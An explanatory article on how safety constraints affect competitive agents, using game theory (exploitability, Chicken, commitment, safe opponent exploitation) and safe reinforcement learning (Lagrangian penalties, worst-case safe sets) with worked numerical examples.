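# When safety constraints make competitive agents passive, deadlocked or exploitable

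## What is a safety constraint in a competitive game?

A safety constraint is a limit on what an agent may do or risk, and the agent keeps to it even when breaking it would help it win. For example, suppose a four-legged robot has to guard a line on a small field, and it loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or starts a collision. If a human attacker walks straight at it, stepping aside gives up the line, while stepping forward to block may end in a collision. Standing still works only if the human decides to stop. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested real robots in contests like this, and the robots lost some by breaking the rules and others by letting the human past.

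If no such rule binds the human, the human is an unconstrained opponent, meaning a rival free of the limit in question, though possibly subject to others. Safety constraints can make a robot fail in different ways: it may give way to a rival, be lured into a foul, or get stuck when it and another robot wait for each other. Saying that an agent "lost because of safety" doesn't distinguish these cases, but game theory has terms that do.

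### Strategies, game values and exploitability

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result also depends on what the others do. A player is anyone who makes choices in the game. A strategy is a player's full plan, with a choice for every situation in which the player might have to move. A mixed strategy involves chance, as when a footballer tosses a coin to decide whether to send a penalty left or right. The best response to an opponent's strategy is the strategy that earns the most against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

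In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives a small example in which Row and Column choose at the same time, and the number where their choices meet in the table is what Column pays Row. The entries on the far right show the least Row can receive from each choice.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 | Least Row can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
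| R1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| R2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| R3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 3 |

Row must account for an opponent who wants the payment low. R1 guarantees Row only 1 and R3 guarantees 3, but R2 guarantees 5. Column can limit Row to 5 by choosing C2. Since both guarantees equal 5, 5 is the game value, the average result each side can guarantee itself. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, provided the players may use mixed strategies.

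Exploitability is how far a strategy's result falls below the game value against the opponent that does best against it. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, used the measure to test poker programs. In simplified notation it is

exploitability(σ) = v − u(σ, b(σ))

where σ is the player's strategy, v is the game value to that player, b(σ) is the opponent's best response to σ, and u is the player's average payoff when the two meet. For Row, R2 has an exploitability of 5 − 5 = 0, R3 of 5 − 3 = 2 and R1 of 5 − 1 = 4.

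Exploitability measures only the worst case, so a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Approximate Exploitability* and suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the winning line. Once one agent's strategy is fixed, finding the best response to it is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, so they trained a second program to beat the first. The second program's winnings are a lower bound on the first program's worst-case loss, since a better opponent might win more.

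Most contests outside board games and poker are not zero-sum. Two drivers who meet at a junction both lose if they crash. In a general-sum game, the players' interests may partly overlap, and there can be several equilibria with different payoffs. For example, two hunters can catch a deer together or a hare each alone. Both hunting the deer is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares, although both hunters would prefer the deer. No single number then serves as the game value, so the formula above has no reference point. In driving or military deterrence, "exploiting" an agent can only mean, more loosely, that the opponent profits at the agent's expense by planning around its limits.

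### How a limit gets into a trained agent

Many competitive machines learn their strategies by reinforcement learning. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. It acts more or less at random at first, but over many rounds the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In game theory, a policy is called a strategy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards. That goal includes safety only if someone writes it into the reward.

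The constrained Markov decision process keeps safety in a separate account. Besides its reward r, every action has a cost c, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 for anything else. In the standard form, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out in detail, the agent must

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the expected value, the sums run over time steps t, γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, and d is the budget. The agent maximizes its average total reward while keeping its average total cost within the budget.

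The budget caps the average cost across games. If d is 0.01, each collision ends the game, and discounting is negligible, the agent can collide in one game out of a hundred and still comply. The budget is therefore a soft constraint, meaning one enforced through a penalty or an allowance for violations. A hard constraint may never be broken. A robot arm whose motors fail above a certain torque needs a hard constraint, because exceeding that torque once can ruin the hardware. Kushwaha and colleagues note that hard constraints are difficult to learn. Engineers therefore often enforce them with a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces any that could lead to a violation. For soft constraints, many algorithms subtract λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is a penalty weight that sets how much each violation lowers the agent's reward in training. The algorithm raises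 λ while the average cost is over budget and lowers it when the average is under budget.

With several players, the model becomes a constrained Markov game. Each player has its own reward, and the next state can depend on every player's actions. In a constrained Nash equilibrium, any player who changes policy alone either breaks the constraint or gains nothing. Altman and Shwartz were the first to study the version of these games with finitely many states and actions, according to *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (2021).

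Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a two-player zero-sum game in which both players share one budget. Either player can push the total over the limit, and their algorithm makes both give up reward to bring it back down. If one player ignored the limit, the other would have to give up all the reward needed to meet it.

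In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024) call constraints coupled when the policies open to one agent depend on what the others are doing. For example, whether a car will cause a collision at a junction depends on the other cars' paths as well as its own. For a single agent, solving the problem with the right penalty weights gives the same optimum as solving it with the budget. Alatur and colleagues prove that this equivalence can fail with several agents, even in games where their incentives are unusually well aligned, and that the penalty method may then return unsafe policies.

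An agent's safety record depends on its opponents, because they help decide which situations arise. Suppose the opponents in training crowd a robot in one game out of twenty, and the robot collides in a fifth of those games. Its collision rate is 1 per cent, within a budget of 2 per cent. If a new opponent crowds it in every game, the same policy leads to collisions in 20 per cent of games. Wu and colleagues make the general point that a policy can satisfy its cost budget against training opponents and exceed it against an unseen one.

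Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, attribute the problem to the standard model's assumption that only the agent's actions affect what happens next. They give the example of a self-driving car merging into a busy lane, where another driver may block it if it merges aggressively, and others may speed up and close the gap if it hesitates. Ganguly and colleagues require the safety limit to hold against the worst opponent policy in the set under consideration. That opponent may not be the one that most reduces the agent's reward, so training against a single adversary may miss either the worst safety violation or the greatest loss of reward. The stricter requirement also makes the agent give up any policy that some opponent in the set could turn into a violation, even if the agent will never meet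 that opponent.

### Four things a constraint can limit

A constraint on actions forbids certain moves outright. A ban on R2 in the table would be an example, as would a rule that a language model must decline certain requests. The opponent cannot add to the forbidden moves, but it may learn what they are.

A constraint on risk allows any move in principle, as long as the danger stays below a limit. The limit may apply to the probability of a crash, or to the average loss across the worst few per cent of cases. The same overtaking manoeuvre may then be allowed on an empty road and forbidden on a crowded one. Unlike a plain ban, this kind of constraint lets an opponent force the agent to drop a move by behaving dangerously enough to push the move's risk over the limit.

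Limits on retaliation restrict how an agent may respond to an attack. They can matter even if no attack comes, because an opponent who expects a mild response has less reason to hold back. But a limit that others can see is also a kind of commitment, and commitments sometimes help the player who makes them.

Finally, a constraint on deception rules out lies, bluffs and feints. How much it hurts the agent depends on what else the agent may do. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. By choosing at random with equal odds, each player guarantees itself an average of zero. If one player must truthfully announce before each round which side it will show, it loses every round, and the value of the game to it falls from 0 to −1. If it may stay silent instead, the value returns to 0, so a ban on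 lying alone does not hurt the player here.

### Passivity, stalemate and exploitation

Passivity means declining to contest when contesting is allowed and would help. In Wu and colleagues' trials, one robot trained under a budget of safety violations defended against a human ten times without breaking a safety rule, but it never kept the human out. A robot trained differently succeeded seven times out of ten under the same rules, so a successful defense was possible.

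A stalemate is a lasting state in which neither side advances because each prefers to wait. The passive defender's opponent advanced and scored, so that game was not a stalemate. A stalemate can also occur when neither player is passive. If moving first leaves a player exposed, waiting is the right choice for both sides, and neither is passing up a move that would benefit it.

An agent can be passive or deadlocked without being highly exploitable. Timbers and colleagues list worst-case losses for some deliberately bad strategies in two-player poker with a limited set of allowed bets. Over one hand in each seat, a player who always folds loses 1.5 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). A player who always calls can lose 2.33, and one who acts at random can lose 8.80. Always folding is the most passive way to play, but it never loses more than the forced bets. A completely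 passive agent can even have an exploitability of zero. In a symmetric game with a value of zero for each side, a robot that stopped every attack and never attacked would always draw, so no opponent could push it below the game value. It would also never beat a weak opponent.

A constraint can also lower an agent's results without making its play exploitable. Suppose a safety rule forbids Row from playing R2 but doesn't restrict Column. R3 now beats R1 whatever Column does, so Row should play R3. Column answers with C1, which would have lost it 7 when Row could play R2, and Row gets 3. The rule has lowered the game's value to Row from 5 to 3, but Row has no better strategy under the rule, and its exploitability in the restricted game is zero.

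If Row plays R1 instead, Column again answers with C1 and Row gets 1, which is 4 points below the original value. The rule accounts for 2 of those points, and Row's poor play under the rule accounts for the other 2. Better training could recover the points lost to poor play. Recovering the points lost to the rule would require relaxing it, limiting Column as well, or changing the game.

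## When does a constraint hurt the player who bears it, and when does it help?

In the game between Row and Column, banning R2 lowered the value to Row from 5 to 3. Banning R1 or R3 would not have lowered it, because Row could still have played R2 and got 5. No ban on Row alone could have raised the value above 5, and in every two-player zero-sum game, a ban on one player alone cannot raise the value to that player.

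To see why, take any strategy the player might use and suppose the opponent answers it in the most damaging way. Call the resulting average score the strategy's worst case. The most the player can guarantee is the highest worst case among its permitted strategies. Now a rule removes some of those strategies. The opponent can still do everything it could do before, so each remaining strategy has the same worst case as it had. The player is picking the highest number from a shorter list, and that number can't be higher than the best one on the full list. If S is the full set of strategies, S′ the part the rule leaves, and τ the opponent's strategy, then

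max over σ in S′ of [min over τ of u(σ, τ)] ≤ max over σ in S of [min over τ of u(σ, τ)]

The argument holds only if the opponent's options stay the same. A rule that binds both players, such as a shared collision budget, can raise one player's value by removing options the other player needed more.

### Rock-paper-scissors without paper

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the game's value to each player is 0, and the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose a rule forbids Ann from playing paper, but Ben may play any move. The table gives Ann's average score against each of Ben's moves.

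| Ben plays | Ann plays rock | Ann plays scissors | Ann plays rock 2/3, scissors 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Paper | −1 | +1 | −1/3 |
| Scissors | +1 | 0 | +2/3 |

If Ann plays rock with probability r, she averages r − 1 against Ben's rock and 1 − 2r against his paper. Raising r helps her against rock and hurts her against paper, so her worst-case average is highest when the two are equal, at r = 2/3, where both are −1/3. She does better against scissors, so Ben has no reason to play it. Ben can hold her to −1/3 by playing rock two-thirds of the time and paper one-third, so −1/3 is the value of the restricted game to Ann.

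She could easily do worse. If she drops paper and splits her play evenly between rock and scissors, Ben plays rock every time and she loses an average of half a point per round. A safety filter added to a player trained for the full game could have this effect if it blocks paper and substitutes rock or scissors at random.

Now suppose Ben hasn't heard of the rule and plays each move a third of the time. Whatever Ann plays, she wins, loses and draws equally often, so her average is 0 and the ban alone doesn't hurt her. The loss of a third of a point arises when Ben knows the rule or works it out. Working it out wouldn't take long, because a player who normally used paper a third of the time would go ten rounds without it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

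A secret ban still hurts the restricted player against some opponents. If Ben played rock every time, an unrestricted Ann could win every round with paper, but under the ban she can at best draw.

A limit on how often a player uses a move can hurt that player far less than a ban. *Semi-restricted Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Spiro, Surya and Zeng, 2023) analyses a match of 3n rounds in which one player must use each move exactly n times and the other plays freely. Both players know the rule, and the free player is sure of winning the last round, when the restricted player has only one move left. Even so, the restricted player's expected loss over the match grows only in proportion to √n. If that player were instead banned from using paper, the expected loss would be n points.

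The best strategy under the quota is to choose among the three moves with equal probability until one runs out, even with 100 rocks, 100 papers and a single scissors left. The player then loses an average of a third of a point per round while two moves remain, and a full point per round once only one is left, but these rounds are usually a small part of a long match. The loss is small because rock-paper-scissors is balanced. In a game where one move beats more moves than it loses to, the free player can repeat that move, and the loss under a quota again grows in proportion to n.

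### Chicken: when the opponent also has something to lose

The proof concerns the payoff a player can guarantee against an opponent who does as much damage as possible. In a zero-sum game, a rational opponent does this because one player's loss is the other's gain. In other games, the opponent pursues its own payoff, and constraining one player may change what the other wants to do.

Chicken is the standard example. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can swerve or go straight. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, uses these payoffs, with Ann's first:

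| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Ann goes straight | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If Ben goes straight with probability s, Ann averages −s by swerving and (1 − s) − 10s = 1 − 11s by going straight. These payoffs are equal when s = 0.1. Each driver then goes straight 10 per cent of the time and averages −0.1, and they crash in 1 per cent of encounters.

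If a rule forbids Ann to go straight and Ben knows it, he gets 0 for swerving and +1 for going straight, so he goes straight and Ann gets −1. If instead her steering is locked so that she can't swerve, and Ben knows it, he gets −1 for swerving and −10 for going straight, so he swerves and Ann gets +1. The locked steering lowers the score Ann can guarantee from −1 to −10, but she still does better with it because Ben also wants to avoid a crash.

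As in rock-paper-scissors, most of the effect depends on what the opponent knows. If Ben is unaware of either constraint and goes straight 10 per cent of the time, Ann averages −0.1 whichever of her two moves she has lost. If Ben learns that she cannot go straight, her average falls by a further 0.9 points, but if he learns that her steering is locked, it rises by 1.1. Keeping the lock secret does make crashes more frequent, with one in 10 per cent of encounters.

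Swerving is Ben's best choice if he thinks Ann is more than 10 per cent likely to go straight. If a crash lost him 100 points instead of 10, the threshold would be 1 per cent. A careful opponent therefore gives way on less evidence of recklessness when a crash would be worse.

Ganzfried proposes that a player allow for reckless opponents by assuming that the opponent will do the most damaging thing with some probability ε and otherwise respond sensibly. In this game of Chicken, a driver who sets ε above 0.1 should always swerve. Always swerving also has the best worst case, but Ganzfried describes it as far too conservative against a rational opponent. It protects the driver from a crash, but any opponent who expects it can take the bridge every time.

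### Binding oneself, and what kind of binding helps

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), argued that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up the freedom to back down. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to persuade the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so isn't convincing, because he would say it even if he were willing to pay more. He therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale, he will accept the buyer's offer.

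The forfeit is a soft constraint, so it helps the buyer only if it is large enough to deter them from paying a higher price. With a forfeit of $1,000, the buyer would still rather pay $18,000 than lose the house, and a seller who knew this could hold out for that price.

Schelling's argument holds only under certain conditions, which Chicken illustrates. The commitment must be visible. If Ben doesn't know about the locked steering, Ann gains nothing from it and can no longer swerve. For the same reason, Schelling observed, a person can sometimes defend against a threat by being impossible to reach. The commitment must also be irreversible, or at least hard to undo, since Ben can stay on course and wait if he thinks Ann can unlock the wheel. And it must come first. If Ben has already locked his own steering, Ann's lock gives both −10. Finally, the opponent must still be able to change course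 and must want to avoid the crash.

Ann's two constraints are equally strict but have opposite results. Locked steering is a constraint on yielding, because it stops her from giving way. A company with a firm policy against paying ransoms has the same kind of constraint. The ban on going straight is a constraint on pressing, which means she can't carry on when the other side refuses to give way. A car that must brake for anyone who steps into the road is constrained in this second way.

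Most safety constraints on machines limit how hard an agent can press its rivals. They also tend to meet Schelling's conditions for commitment unintentionally. Before the agent meets its rivals, a developer has often announced the rule and built it in so that the agent can't drop it under pressure. The rule then works as a credible promise to give way. Openness about a constraint and protection against tampering give the public good reason to trust the agent, but in a game like Chicken they also let a rival count on winning.

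Like a limit on pressing an opponent, a limit on retaliation can hurt the player who bears it, because in repeated dealings the threat of punishment may keep the other side cooperative. But a limit on pressing that the opponent knows about isn't always a handicap. Its effect depends on whether the opponent responds to restraint with aggression or with restraint of its own.

### Restraint between competing firms

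Economists worked out this dependence for competing firms. In *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer called actions strategic substitutes if more aggressive play by one firm makes aggression less profitable for its rival, and strategic complements if it makes aggression more profitable. Actions in Chicken are strategic substitutes, because the best response to a driver who goes straight is to swerve. Firms' choices of how much to produce are usually strategic substitutes too, while their choices of price are usually strategic complements.

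In a hypothetical market, two firms with no costs choose how much to produce, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If a rule limits the first firm to 3 units, the second expands to 4.5, the price settles at 4.5, and the first firm's profit falls to 13.5 while its rival's rises to 20.25. If the first firm instead commits to producing 6, the second cuts back to 3 and the first earns 18.

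In the second market the firms choose prices. Each firm's sales equal 6 minus its own price plus its rival's price. In equilibrium both charge 6 and earn 36. Now suppose a rule forbids the first firm to charge less than 8. The second firm knows it won't be undercut, so it raises its price to 7. The first firm then sells 5 units at 8 and earns 40, which is 4 more than it earned without the rule. Both rules keep the first firm from competing hard, but only the limit on output hurts it.

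The deer hunt is like the price market. If everyone knows that one hunter can't hunt hares, the other can hunt the deer without fear of being left alone, and both are better off.

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (1984), classified a firm's early commitments by whether they make it tough, which lowers its rival's profit, or soft, which raises it. If the rival will stay in the market regardless, a firm generally does better to look tough under strategic substitutes and soft under strategic complements. If the firm wants to keep the rival out, toughness is better in both cases, because the rival stays away only if it expects to lose money. In the price market, the rule that raised the first firm's profit to 40 also raised its rival's from 36 to 49. If entering the market cost 40, the rival would have stayed out before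 the rule but would enter after it. A restraint that softens competition with an established rival can therefore also attract a new one.

### What a guaranteed score costs

Some players constrain their own results instead of their moves, by using only strategies that researchers on poker and similar games call safe. Ganzfried defines a safe strategy in a two-player zero-sum game as one that guarantees at least the value of the game on average. Safety in this sense has nothing to do with avoiding harm. A robot could collide with its opponent in every match and still play safely, as long as the collisions didn't bring its average score below the game value.

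This floor doesn't reduce what a player can guarantee, because equilibrium strategies already meet it, but it can reduce the player's winnings against weak opponents. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) points out that an equilibrium player in a symmetric zero-sum game never loses on average but may win nothing, however badly the opponent plays. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with equal probability averages 0 even against someone who always plays rock. Switching to paper would win every round until the opponent switched to scissors.

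*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) measures this trade-off in matching pennies. Suppose a player believes that the opponent always shows heads, acts on that belief with probability λ, and otherwise plays the equal mix. If the belief is right, the player averages λ out of a possible 1, a shortfall of 1 − λ. If the opponent always shows tails instead, the player averages −λ, a shortfall of 1 + λ. The two shortfalls add up to 2 whatever λ is, and no strategy can reduce one without increasing the other. Any λ above 0 also puts the player's worst-case average below the 0 that the equal mix guarantees.

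Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm, two researchers on computer poker, found in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) that a player can exploit an opponent without risking the game value when the opponent makes gifts. An opponent's strategy is a gift if it isn't a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the player's. By playing that equilibrium strategy against a gift, the player earns more than the game value. The player can track this surplus and later risk up to that amount on a strategy aimed at the opponent's weakness. Ganzfried and Sandholm had once conjectured that safe exploitation was impossible and later disproved the conjecture themselves, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*.

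Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move averages 0 against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often. A player who insists on guaranteeing an average of at least 0 can therefore never exploit an opponent who keeps playing rock, even after a thousand rocks in a row.

The version in which Ann can't play paper does have gifts. Its value to her is −1/3, and when Ben plays scissors against her best mix she averages +2/3, which is 1 point above the floor. Suppose Ben, unaware of the ban, plays scissors in the first round. Ann banks 1 point. She suspects he will play scissors again and wants to answer with rock. At worst, Ben plays paper and she gets −1. That is 2/3 below the floor, which is less than the point she has banked. If he plays paper, she has 1/3 left and has to return to the mix. If he plays scissors again, she wins a point, 4/3 above the floor, and her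 bank grows to 7/3.

The bank records average results, so luck doesn't change it. If Ben had opened with paper and Ann's mix had happened to produce scissors, she would have won the round but banked nothing, because her mix averages exactly −1/3 against paper. If lucky wins counted as gifts, she could risk money that she hadn't gained on average, and the guarantee would fail.

The method must start from an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for large games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em contains about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, and programs that play it rely on approximate equilibria. Jeary and Turrini therefore lower the floor to the worst-case result of the player's existing strategy. The player can then accumulate and use gifts as before, but with a weaker guarantee.

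Allowing the player a small loss can also permit exploitation. This works in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a strict floor rules out all exploitation but a small fixed allowance for the entire match is enough. Müller and colleagues prove that a player can keep its total expected loss below the gap between the best and worst results of a single round, however long the match. Against an opponent who sticks to a bad strategy, the same player still wins an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their algorithm starts close to the equilibrium mix and gives a small weight to a second strategy that learns from results. Each time the equilibrium mix has done much worse than some alternative, the algorithm restarts the learner with double the weight. The full result applies when the equilibrium strategy uses every available move, and the guarantee weakens as the rarest move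 becomes rarer.

### Checking an exploit before using it

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, July 2026) takes a more direct approach. Before playing a planned deviation, its program calculates how much that deviation could lose. The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions. It treats a habit as real only when the statistical evidence puts it clearly outside the range expected in equilibrium. It then computes a counter-strategy, assuming that the opponent follows the habit with some probability and plays freely otherwise.

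Before playing the counter-strategy, the program searches the whole game for the opponent's best reply and calculates how far that reply would push the program's average result below the game value. If the loss exceeds a preset budget, the program keeps to a more cautious strategy instead. A mistaken view of the opponent can therefore reduce its winnings but can't push its worst-case expected loss over the budget.

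Li and Huang tested the program in Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Against 24 flawed opponents in 800-hand matches, the certified program was gaining an average of 0.209 chips per hand by the final fifth of the match. A more cautious method, which waited until trial deviations had made money, gained 0.034. A bolder method used the same model of the opponent but played an all-out response to it half the time. It gained 0.227, slightly more than the certified program, but a well-prepared opponent could have taken 2.04 chips per hand from it.

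In tests against an opponent that recalculated its best response each time the program changed strategy, the program lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand with the budget check switched off. With the check on, its worst expected loss on any hand was about 0.06 chips.

The budget lowers the floor by allowing an expected loss of up to 0.15 chips on every hand, or 120 chips over 800 hands, whereas the allowance that Müller and colleagues prove sufficient stays fixed however long the match lasts. The program's caution also reduced its gains. A player with perfect knowledge of the 24 opponents would have gained 1.169 chips per hand, more than five times what the program gained. Much of the shortfall arose because small habits were hard to confirm. Of 12 opponents whose errors were spread thinly over many decisions, the program found enough evidence to act against 1 within 800 hands and 7 within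 5,000.

In poker, some of that evidence never appears unless the player pays for it. A player who folds doesn't show any cards, so the hands that reach a showdown are a biased sample. If someone used only showdowns to estimate how often an opponent folds strong cards, the estimate would be zero no matter how many showdowns they saw. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026), the player sometimes checks or calls to the end, which reveals the opponent's cards whenever the opponent doesn't fold. The player knows how often each card is dealt, and can subtract how often it is shown to find how often the opponent folds it.

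Guo requires these probes to respect the floor as well, and calculates how often a player can steer the game to a given decision without going below it. A player can never reach some decisions this way, so one who won't risk any of the game value can't collect evidence there, however long the match. A player allowed a small loss can reach them, at first with a frequency proportional to that loss, so doubling a small allowance roughly halves the number of hands needed to measure the habit.

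## Why does training under safety constraints produce passive play and stalemates?

The players in the last section chose the best strategy their rules allowed. Trained agents often do worse because they play passively. A small game shows how a penalty for unsafe contact can cause this passivity.

Two agents contest a strip of ground, and in each round each one advances or holds. If both hold, or both advance and block each other, both score 0. If only one advances, it scores 1 and the holder loses 1. Advancing risks contact, with a probability of 0.05 against a holder and 0.5 if both advance. In training, each contact subtracts the penalty weight λ from an advancing agent's score.

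Against an opponent that holds, advancing earns an average of 1 − 0.05λ and holding earns 0, so advancing is better if λ is below 20. Against an opponent that advances, advancing earns −0.5λ and holding earns −1, so advancing is better only if λ is below 2.

| Penalty weight | Best reply to a holder | Best reply to an advancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Advance | Advance |
| Between 2 and 20 | Advance | Hold |
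| Above 20 | Hold | Hold |

Two agents with weights above 20 deadlock. Neither ever moves, and neither would gain by moving alone. An unconstrained opponent, which is not penalized for contact, can advance and take 1 point from such an agent every round.

At a penalty weight of 10, the agent still advances against an opponent that holds, and earns an average of 0.5. But the opponent can stop it by standing closer. Once the contact risk passes 0.10, the expected penalty is larger than the point the agent could win, so the agent holds. It also holds against an opponent that always advances, because it would lose an average of 5 by advancing too and only 1 by holding.

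Between 2 and 20, the game is a version of Chicken, and two identical agents can end up in different roles. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross a grid on conflicting paths. Each agent received a reward for reaching the far side, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. Although their starting positions were symmetric, the agent that found the reward first learned to go straight across, and the other learned to step aside or wait. Both could still reach their goals, so the yielding agent lost only a little time, but in the advance-or-hold game it would lose a point every round. Reddi and Vinnicombe don't say how many training runs they did, so it's hard to know how regularly the roles split this way.

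### How the penalty weight rises and overshoots

So far the penalty weight has been fixed. Algorithms that raise and lower it during training to meet a budget are called Lagrangian methods. After each batch of games, they update the weight as follows, never letting it fall below zero:

new λ = old λ + α × (average cost − budget)

Here α is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight as a learned price of violation.

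Suppose the agent trains against an opponent that always holds, with a budget of 0.01 contacts per round and a step size of 10. While the agent advances, its contact rate is 0.05, so each update adds 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4 to the weight. It keeps advancing for about fifty updates, over budget the whole time, until the weight passes 20. Then it holds, its contact rate drops to 0, and each update lowers the weight by only 0.1. When the weight falls back below 20, the agent advances for one update, which adds 0.4, and then holds for about four.

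Over the long run, this agent advances a fifth of the time and meets its budget, but at any given moment its policy is either to always advance, which produces five times the permitted contact rate, or to never advance. If a developer stops training at a random point in this cycle, there is about a four-in-five chance of getting the agent that never advances. The best policy within the budget would advance at random in one round out of five. No penalty weight makes that policy the only optimal one, because at a weight of exactly 20, advancing and holding score equally well.

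Real agents change more gradually, but they have the same problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that the weight is a running total of past violations, so it responds late and stays high after the violations have stopped. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as alternation between unsafe and overly conservative policies. Some newer methods use a neural network to set a separate weight for each state, but they can also over-penalise safe states close to a hazard. In a contest, the states close to the opponent often matter most.

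With a budget of zero, the penalty weight can't fall. The average cost is never negative, so each update either raises the weight or leaves it unchanged. An agent that has stopped advancing because of the penalty then has no incentive to start again.

Doing nothing is also the easiest way to comply, because an agent can stand still without learning the distance and timing it needs to advance without contact. In the first million time steps of training, a simulated driver in *BXRL* (2026) learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the rightmost lane. It learned to speed up only after 4 million steps, and then it collided more often because the reward for extra speed outweighed the collision penalties. With a heavy enough penalty, speeding up would reduce its total reward, and the driver would have little reason to leave the rightmost lane.

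Several methods try to make the weight respond sooner. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed basing it on the current violation and its trend as well as the running total. Zhang and colleagues add an estimate of the disturbances that the changing policy causes, and start with a loose budget that tightens smoothly. In benchmark tasks, their method cut the rate of violations by up to 74 per cent while earning comparable rewards. Those experiments show steadier training, but they don't show whether the agents would perform well against a rival.

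A simpler remedy is to reward the agent for moving. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car-like robot that gets 500 points for leaving a dead end and loses 100 for a collision or 500 for a crash. The robot also gets a small reward for any movement, to discourage freezing. In a contest, however, an agent can move without resisting its opponent. In the trials by Wu and colleagues, the passive defender crossed the field and let the human past.

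Researchers also use "overly conservative" for much milder caution, where agents keep playing but earn somewhat less reward. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) applies the phrase to a standard Lagrangian method in tasks where several agents had to keep up a target speed together. The Lagrangian method's best policies within the budget earned an average reward of 1,593, about 7 per cent less than the 1,709 earned by the paper's own method. Its final safety cost was also lower, at 1.5 against 12.3.

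### Planning for the worst opponent

A penalty limits violations on average, but some safety filters must keep the agent safe whatever the opponent does. The agent may then enter only states from which it can continue to guarantee its safety. In reachability analysis, the branch of control theory that calculates which states a system can be forced into, the largest set of such states is the maximal robust controlled-invariant set. "Invariant" means that the agent can always stay inside the set, and "robust" means that no opponent can force it out.

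Take a robot that moves at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², under a rule that blames it for any contact while it is moving. It needs half a second and 0.5 m to stop, so it can safely come within 0.5 m of a standing opponent before it brakes. If the opponent may charge at 2 m/s, the opponent can cover another metre in that half-second, and the robot has to start braking 1.5 m away. For a robot at speed v with braking rate a, facing an opponent with top speed u, the distance is

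v²/(2a) + uv/a

The first term is the robot's stopping distance, and the second is the distance the opponent can cover while the robot stops. When the two are 0.5 m apart, the robot has to keep below about 0.83 m/s instead of travelling at 2 m/s. The opponent can cause this slowdown without charging, because the limit depends only on what it could do.

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) calculates such distances for simulated air taxis, which can't stop in mid-air. To guarantee the required separation of 2,200 feet whatever another taxi did, a taxi had to be 4,600 feet away from it. Cooperating taxis can come closer because each can rely on the other to turn away.

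In a game with finitely many states, a program can find the safe set by working backwards. It first marks every state that breaks the rule. Then it marks each state where it is the opponent's turn and at least one move leads to a marked state, and each state where it is the agent's turn and every move leads to a marked state. It repeats this step until it finds nothing new to mark. The agent can guarantee its safety from any state left unmarked.

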